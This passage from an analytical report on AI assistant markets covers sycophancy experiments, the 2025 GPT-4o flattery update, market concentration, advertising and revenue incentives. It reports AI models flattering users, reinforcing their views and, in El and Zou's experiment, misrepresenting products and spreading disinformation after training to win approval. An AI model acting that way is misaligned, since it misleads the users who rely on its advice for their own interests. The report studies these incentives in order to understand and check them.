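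The studies also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people intended to do and compared one AI with another, so they couldn't tell whether the approving version left people worse off than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann did make that comparison. Frank feedback doesn't always improve results. When Naveed and Fain asked another 198 people to revise emails with an AI's help, users of the objective version wrote no better final drafts than the others.

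Nobody in these experiments used an assistant for months. Conlon and Schwardmann's sessions typically lasted an hour, and their results didn't change noticeably over the ten tasks. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, users of the flattering version increasingly felt that it understood them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. Experience might therefore help people discount flattery, but regular users may also differ from other people in other ways.

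Ratings only imperfectly predict whether customers would leave. Similar numbers of people dropped out of each AI group in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but the researchers paid them a bonus for finishing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery and then used it only for practical tasks. A company could therefore lose some of a user's conversations even if the user doesn't switch to a rival.

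### From users' approval to training

Developers can train models to flatter users without intending to. They often train models using people's choices between two answers, or using a second model's predictions of those choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched a user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

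Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this method to three collections of human choices.

| Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Preference for agreement when a moral or personal claim was wrong |
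|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to a site that ranks models (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| People in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The last column is the share of cases where the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share where it agreed less. Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified. But the preference for agreeing with people who are wrong about moral or personal matters is by far the strongest in Chatbot Arena. Visitors there usually compare answers from different models, which makes it the closest of the three to a competitive market.

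Even a weak preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect on training. The more agreeable answer won about 59% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons that didn't end in a tie. A model trained only to win would give the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers every time, not just 59% of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

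Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI took only a few days to correct the problem. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when users liked the model. Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and reported that several journalists were already looking into the story.

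This case supports the claim that training on approval can produce flattery, although OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI said it had acted on early usage and internal signals and didn't mention customers leaving for rivals. The flattery was extreme enough to make the news, but a smaller increase might have pleased the same test users and gone unnoticed.

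### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it deceptive. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news.

In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and, in the version shown below, also trained it to predict their comments. The trained model then competed against its original version on new products. Its instructions throughout were to stay truthful.

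| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
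| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou also found that populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts rose for both models. The only measure that fell was disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

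El and Zou's best-known figures are larger than those in the table, partly because they are relative increases. They report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods. The table pairs each win rate with the deception measured in the same trained model.

Deception was rare in the sales task and wasn't the main reason Llama won. After training, Llama won about 59 more contests per 1,000, but only 26 pitches per 1,000 misrepresented the product, three more than before. Most of the extra wins must therefore have come from pitches without detected misrepresentation, so a company that checked for false claims could probably have kept most of the gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40%, even though Qwen hardly won any more sales.

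El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the simulated customers' tastes were a fair guide to people's first impressions of sales pitches. El and Zou did not run this check for campaign statements or social media posts.

But neither the simulated customers nor the real people received a product. A buyer who wanted a silicone watch case might return one made of another material, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. The experiment leaves out these consequences, which do much to make honesty profitable. Simulated voters also can't find out after an election that a candidate misled them.

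The experiment did not vary the number of competing companies. During training, each draft competed only with another draft from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its model to increase sales could get the same result. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a company optimises for immediate approval, but not whether more rivals make the problem worse.

### Whether newer models flatter more

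If competition were steadily increasing flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest few models favored the user's leaning somewhat less than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically insignificant. Even if that trend continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot.

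This is evidence against a rapid race to flatter users, but it doesn't show what is holding companies back. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that models may already flatter users about as much as users like. Companies may also be training against sycophancy to avoid another episode like the GPT-4o update. The test covered only first replies about the decisions in the experiment, so flattery could still have increased in long conversations about personal problems.

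The shared bias also limits what a user can gain by consulting a second company's model, which would probably favour the same side. In Collina and colleagues' theory, users are protected when advisers' biases offset one another, but this doesn't happen when every adviser is biased towards what the user already thinks.

Memory could make the problem worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, the rate of unjustified agreement rose by 7 percentage points.

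## How concentrated the AI industry is and how it earns its money

A user who suspects an assistant of bias can ask another one, but this helps only if the company behind it has different incentives. The number of such companies depends on the part of the industry, since some markets have one dominant firm and others have dozens of competitors. Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent them to model developers. The developers either run an assistant themselves or sell access to their models to other businesses.

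### Chips and computing power

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most AI systems, in 2023. That share alone puts the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, at 8,100 or more. The three largest cloud providers had 74% of their market, so its HHI was at least 1,825, even if all three were the same size. US agencies would call a market with that minimum score highly concentrated.

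The chip market looks less concentrated if it includes more than GPUs. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which aren't GPUs but do the same work. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count Google's chips as a new challenge to Nvidia's near-monopoly.

Computing power is spread more widely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media, among other things. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, partly because it is unclear how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of their business.

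The leading labs' low share of the world's computing power may grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

These companies also depend on one another. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose Gemini competes with Claude, and has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for computing power. OpenAI has also signed a cloud contract with Google. The HHI is calculated as if they were all independent rivals, but a company that supplies its competitors can raise their costs or serve its own products first when chips are short.

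### Model developers

The market for language models is much more open. According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price has grown from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically stays in this group for only a few months.

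Reliable market shares for models are hard to get, but the HHI of a market with *n* firms can't be lower than 10,000/*n*, its value when all the firms are equally large. This minimum is 1,250 for the eight leading developers and 213 for all 47. The true figures must be higher because the firms differ in size. The OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

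Many of the 47 publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. These models make market shares harder to interpret. If 20% of businesses ran the same open-weight model on their own servers, its developer would have a 20% share but couldn't raise those businesses' costs or read their customers' conversations. Users could still suffer from the lack of variety, because two assistants built on that model would tend to make the same mistakes, so asking both would be a poor way to check an answer.

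The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Strong competition could explain this, but a monopolist also lowers its price when its costs fall. For example, if buyers want 120 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, a monopolist whose cost per unit falls from $60 to zero cuts its price from $90 to $60. The frequent changes in which developers lead are therefore better evidence of competition than the price cuts.

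Cheaper models don't guarantee lower bills. Developers charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes 20 times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much.

### Consumer assistants

Most users meet the industry through an assistant, and here a few companies clearly lead. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives ChatGPT 46.4% of the world market in May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. The figures come from Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates how many different people use each assistant's app or website. The HHI is

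46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 3,026

plus fewer than 140 points for all the smaller assistants. Other ways of counting make the same market look much more concentrated.

| What is counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the app or website | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030–3,170 |
| Website visits | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 |
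| Website visits in the United States | October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 4,460 |
| Website and app sessions | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | above 6,500 |

The website figures come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates by the data company Similarweb for seven assistants. The session figures come from the marketing firm Graphite, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

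ChatGPT's share is larger by sessions than by people because its users open it more often and stay longer. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts average use at 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each. User counts therefore show how many people have tried an alternative, but session counts show which company can influence them.

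OpenAI opened this market when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Two years later, ChatGPT still had 87.2% of visits to generative AI websites, according to Similarweb data in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. Momentic's figures, which cover a slightly different set of assistants, show how market share changed after that.

| Share of website visits | May 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
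|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 7.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| HHI | 6,350 | 5,580 | 4,740 | 3,840 | 3,920 | 3,970 |

Concentration fell quickly until the spring of 2026 and has edged up since. ChatGPT's visits fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while its rivals grew.

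These figures leave out businesses that connect their own software to a model, and that market looks different. Anthropic has only about a tenth of consumer use, but its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) attributes about 45% of Anthropic's revenue to selling direct access to its models. Shares of business use also depend on whether one counts the company that sells access or the company that developed the model, since Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models through their own cloud services. A business that buys from Microsoft has a choice of sellers but is still using OpenAI's model.

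### Will a few firms take over?

A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two could. In symbols, the cost of supplying everyone satisfies

*C*(*Q*<sub>1</sub> + *Q*<sub>2</sub>) < *C*(*Q*<sub>1</sub>) + *C*(*Q*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year to run for each user. One company can serve 100 million people for $2 billion in the first year. If two companies each train a model and serve half of those people, they spend $3 billion in total.

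Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, consider two ways competition could be harmed. The market could *tip*, meaning an early lead brings in users, money and data that extend the lead until nobody can catch up. Developers could also combine with the companies that supply their chips and data or that sell products built on their models. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, says that the cost of computing power and the amount of data needed could make the market for the most advanced models extremely concentrated.

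Athey and Scott Morton add distribution to the list of bottlenecks. Established companies control phones, office software and online platforms, so a better assistant may struggle to reach people if a rival controls the device, software or platform where it would appear.

Goldstein and Salib reply that building the best model first costs far more than matching it six months later. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen have repeatedly released open-weight models that would have been among the world's best six months earlier, at a fraction of the training cost. This limits what the leading developer can charge. If the newest model is worth $30 a month to someone and a free model six months behind it is worth $24, the leader can charge that person at most $6 a month.

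They also argue that user data has become less important. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, so they compete to build good training problems instead of collecting the most conversations. The warnings from Korinek and Vipra and others came before this change.

Recent history supports Goldstein and Salib's argument about models. It supports their argument about computing power less, because Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to pull ahead there. The OECD also warns that developers may give selected partners early access to their best models. Goldstein and Salib's argument about data concerns what a company needs to build a capable model. But a rival can match an established assistant's model in six months and still lack the conversations from which that assistant learns what a particular user wants,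 worries about and can afford.

Goldstein and Salib go further and suggest that some market power could be useful, because the prospect of profit encourages companies to innovate. That prospect may lead companies to build more capable assistants, but a more capable assistant can also be better at selling things to its user. We can therefore infer little from their argument about whose interests the extra capability would serve.

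### What keeps users where they are

An assistant that remembers past conversations gets more useful over time, and a new one starts from nothing. An account may also hold files, instructions and connections to a person's email or calendar. This makes switching harder, and because most assistants are already free to start with, companies can't make up for the inconvenience by offering new users a much lower price.

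This effect is hard to measure from usage figures. Rijo reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25%. More users may have stayed because leaving was hard or because the product improved.

One episode suggests that switching AI assistants was still fairly easy in early 2026. OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, and Anthropic turned down a partnership with the department. Huang reports that Americans then uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in one week of March, and that many seemed to move to Claude. For five days, Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT. These users were reacting to something in the news, whereas users who don't notice that an assistant is steering or flattering them have no such reason to leave, even if switching is easy.

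Most users also have no second assistant to compare with. In January 2026, one in five AI users had more than one AI app, according to data from the research company Apptopia cited in Fortune (2026).

Default placement reaches people who never chose an assistant. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes much of Gemini's growth to Google's search engine, Android phones and office software. Google's automatic AI summaries kept spreading across searches, while use of AI Mode, which people have to select, levelled off and began to decline. Meta AI grew quickly inside apps that billions of people already had.

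But owning widely used products doesn't guarantee success in AI. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and its office software, yet The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) reports that the 365 Copilot app lost 31% of its American users in a year. Gemini's share of website visits fell for four months in a row after June 2026, though many people use it in ways that website figures don't count.

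### How each kind of revenue affects advice

A deployer's revenue model determines which answers are profitable. For example, the consultant from the first section can buy either a $150 pair of headphones worth $200 to them or a $190 pair worth $210. The cheaper pair leaves the consultant $30 better off than the more expensive one.

| The deployer earns | Its revenue if the consultant buys the $150 pair | Its revenue if the consultant buys the $190 pair | What else raises its revenue |
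|---|---|---|---|
| A subscription of $20 a month | $20 | $20 | Renewals |
| A fee per token | Depends on length | Depends on length | More steps and longer answers |
| 2 cents for each ad shown | Depends on length | Depends on length | Longer conversations, better-targeted ads |
| A 10% commission | $15 | $19 | More purchases |
| A $15 fee for any sale | $15 | $15 | More purchases |

With a percentage commission, the deployer gains $4 by giving advice that costs the consultant $30. A fee that is the same for every product removes this conflict, but the deployer still earns nothing if the best advice is to keep the old headphones. A shop that runs its own assistant has a similar interest in sales. Sensor Tower reports that shoppers who use Amazon's assistant, Rufus, are nearly twice as likely to buy as those who don't. People who already plan to buy may be more likely to use it, so this doesn't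 show how many sales Rufus causes.

A subscription gives the company no reason to prefer either pair, but it does encourage the company to please users enough that they renew, which may mean flattering them, and to save money by answering with a cheaper model when they won't notice. Usage fees encourage unnecessary work. They are probably safest when the buyer is a business that can compare the bill with the results, and riskier when an agent works for hours on a task its user can't assess. Capping usage fees may not protect buyers, because in Athey and Scott Morton's model a monopolist that can't raise one fee raises the other.

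The largest assistants earn their money in different ways. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) found that the top three differed widely in their share of daily users and revenue per user in December 2025. User spending is growing. Sensor Tower expected people to spend over $4 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026, and estimated that Claude's monthly revenue per American mobile user rose from less than $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026.

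### Advertising in ChatGPT

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI began testing advertisements on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers, that it labels them and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers never see conversations. It chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and, unless users turn this off, by their past chats and the ads they have responded to. It doesn't show ads near subjects such as health and politics, or to users it believes are under 18. Users can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day.

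OpenAI argues that ads pay for good free access for people who can't or won't subscribe. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents ads as one source of income alongside subscriptions, business contracts and usage fees. A company with several sources of income depends less on any one of them, so it can more easily turn down advertising money that would damage users' trust.

Advertising grew quickly, and by 31 August it was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers. Similarweb estimated that 14% of American ChatGPT conversations carried an ad in May and 26% in June, though its article gives the June figure as a share of responses. The Next Web reported that people clicked on 0.5% of the ads.

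In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. That would be about $36 per weekly user, compared with about 83 cents at the August rate, based on the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September. Even the 2026 target would be hard to meet, because ads would have to bring in an average of more than six times the August rate for the rest of the year.

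OpenAI could try to close this gap by showing more ads, targeting them better, charging more for them or keeping people in conversation longer. Similarweb found that about a fifth of the ads people saw appeared ten or more messages into a conversation. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent, but longer conversations now bring in more money.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that same February that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that people bring personal problems and difficult work to an assistant and shouldn't have to wonder whether someone is trying to sell them something. It also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to make people spend more time with Claude. It planned to rely on subscriptions and business contracts instead, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever changed this policy.

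The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic has fewer free users to show ads to and earns much of its money from businesses. It covers only Anthropic's own assistant, so a booking site can still build on Claude and ask it to favour sponsors, as in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment. A company without ads also still has a reason to flatter people, since satisfied customers renew.

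Still, the two companies have different incentives around sponsored products, and Collina and colleagues' market alignment condition depends on such differences. This difference helps people who ask both companies or can tell which one gives better advice.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether an app shows ads, where they appear and whether they are labeled. Research panels can estimate how often people see them. It is harder to tell whether ads influence the app's answers, because answers vary between attempts and a company may change its model at any time.

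An outside tester could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, or before and after a brand starts to advertise, and count how often ChatGPT recommends that brand. A large bias would show up quickly, but a small one would take many answers to detect. If ChatGPT normally recommends a brand 20% of the time and advertising raises this to 22%, the tester needs about 6,500 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The accounts would also have to use the same model and have similar histories, which is difficult if paying customers get a better model.

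Such a test would still miss some kinds of influence. A company could train its model on signals that reward longer conversations, which would affect accounts with and without ads alike. It could also have the assistant ask questions that lead users towards sponsors' products, as in Li's experiment. Outsiders would need to see the training goals, the system's instructions and the results of the company's own trials to rule out these kinds of influence.

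In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that people don't mind the ads, but it is weaker evidence that they get good advice, because readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment enjoyed talking to the models that were steering them.

### Moving data to a rival

The OECD recommends that governments promote interoperability (making systems work together) and watch for deals that lock in users. For assistants, interoperability could include letting people move their conversations and saved memories to a rival. European data protection law already gives people a right to a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. Under regulators' guidance, this right doesn't cover what the company has inferred from the data, such as "prefers direct flights" or "worries about money". A new assistant could infer much of this again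 from the old conversations, but only if it can read their format.

Portability would do little for people who haven't noticed a problem with their assistant. A file that helps a new assistant understand its user can also help a seller estimate what that user would pay. If shops offered a discount to anyone who shared their file, they might suspect that those who refused had something to hide. People would be safer if they could choose which parts to move and who receives them. In the theory of voluntary disclosure, buyers gained from this kind of choice by telling different sellers different things.

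Requiring companies to pool all their users' data could help a new company catch up, but in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model it can also give platforms less reason to try new recommendations. Data portability avoids most of that problem because a user's records move only when that user switches platforms.

### Agents that work only for the user

Kapoor and colleagues' "agent advocates" would go further by giving users an assistant with no stake in what they buy. Models have become cheap enough that users could pay for this themselves. In the autumn of 2026, Momentic lists GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens of product pages and reviews and writes 10,000 would cost 25 cents. A 10% commission on the $150 headphones is $15, so even a small improvement in the advice would justify the fee. It would be harder to persuade people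 to pay 25 cents for something that another company appears to give away.

Open-weight models make independent agents more practical, because a consumer group or a small company could run one without a large developer's permission. But the agent would still need access to shops. Huang reports that AI services send a smaller share of visitors to Amazon than to Walmart and Target, and attributes this partly to Amazon's limits on automated visits. A large shop that sells through its own assistant has a strong incentive to keep other agents out, so independent agents may need a legal right to see the prices and products a human customer could see.

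Loyalty to the user is also not enough, because shops can still steer a loyal agent, as in the *CAVEAT* experiment. An independent agent would need to resist such steering well, and its users would need a way to tell whether it did. A consumer organisation could test agents on products whose quality it had already measured, and publish how much money each agent saved or cost its users.
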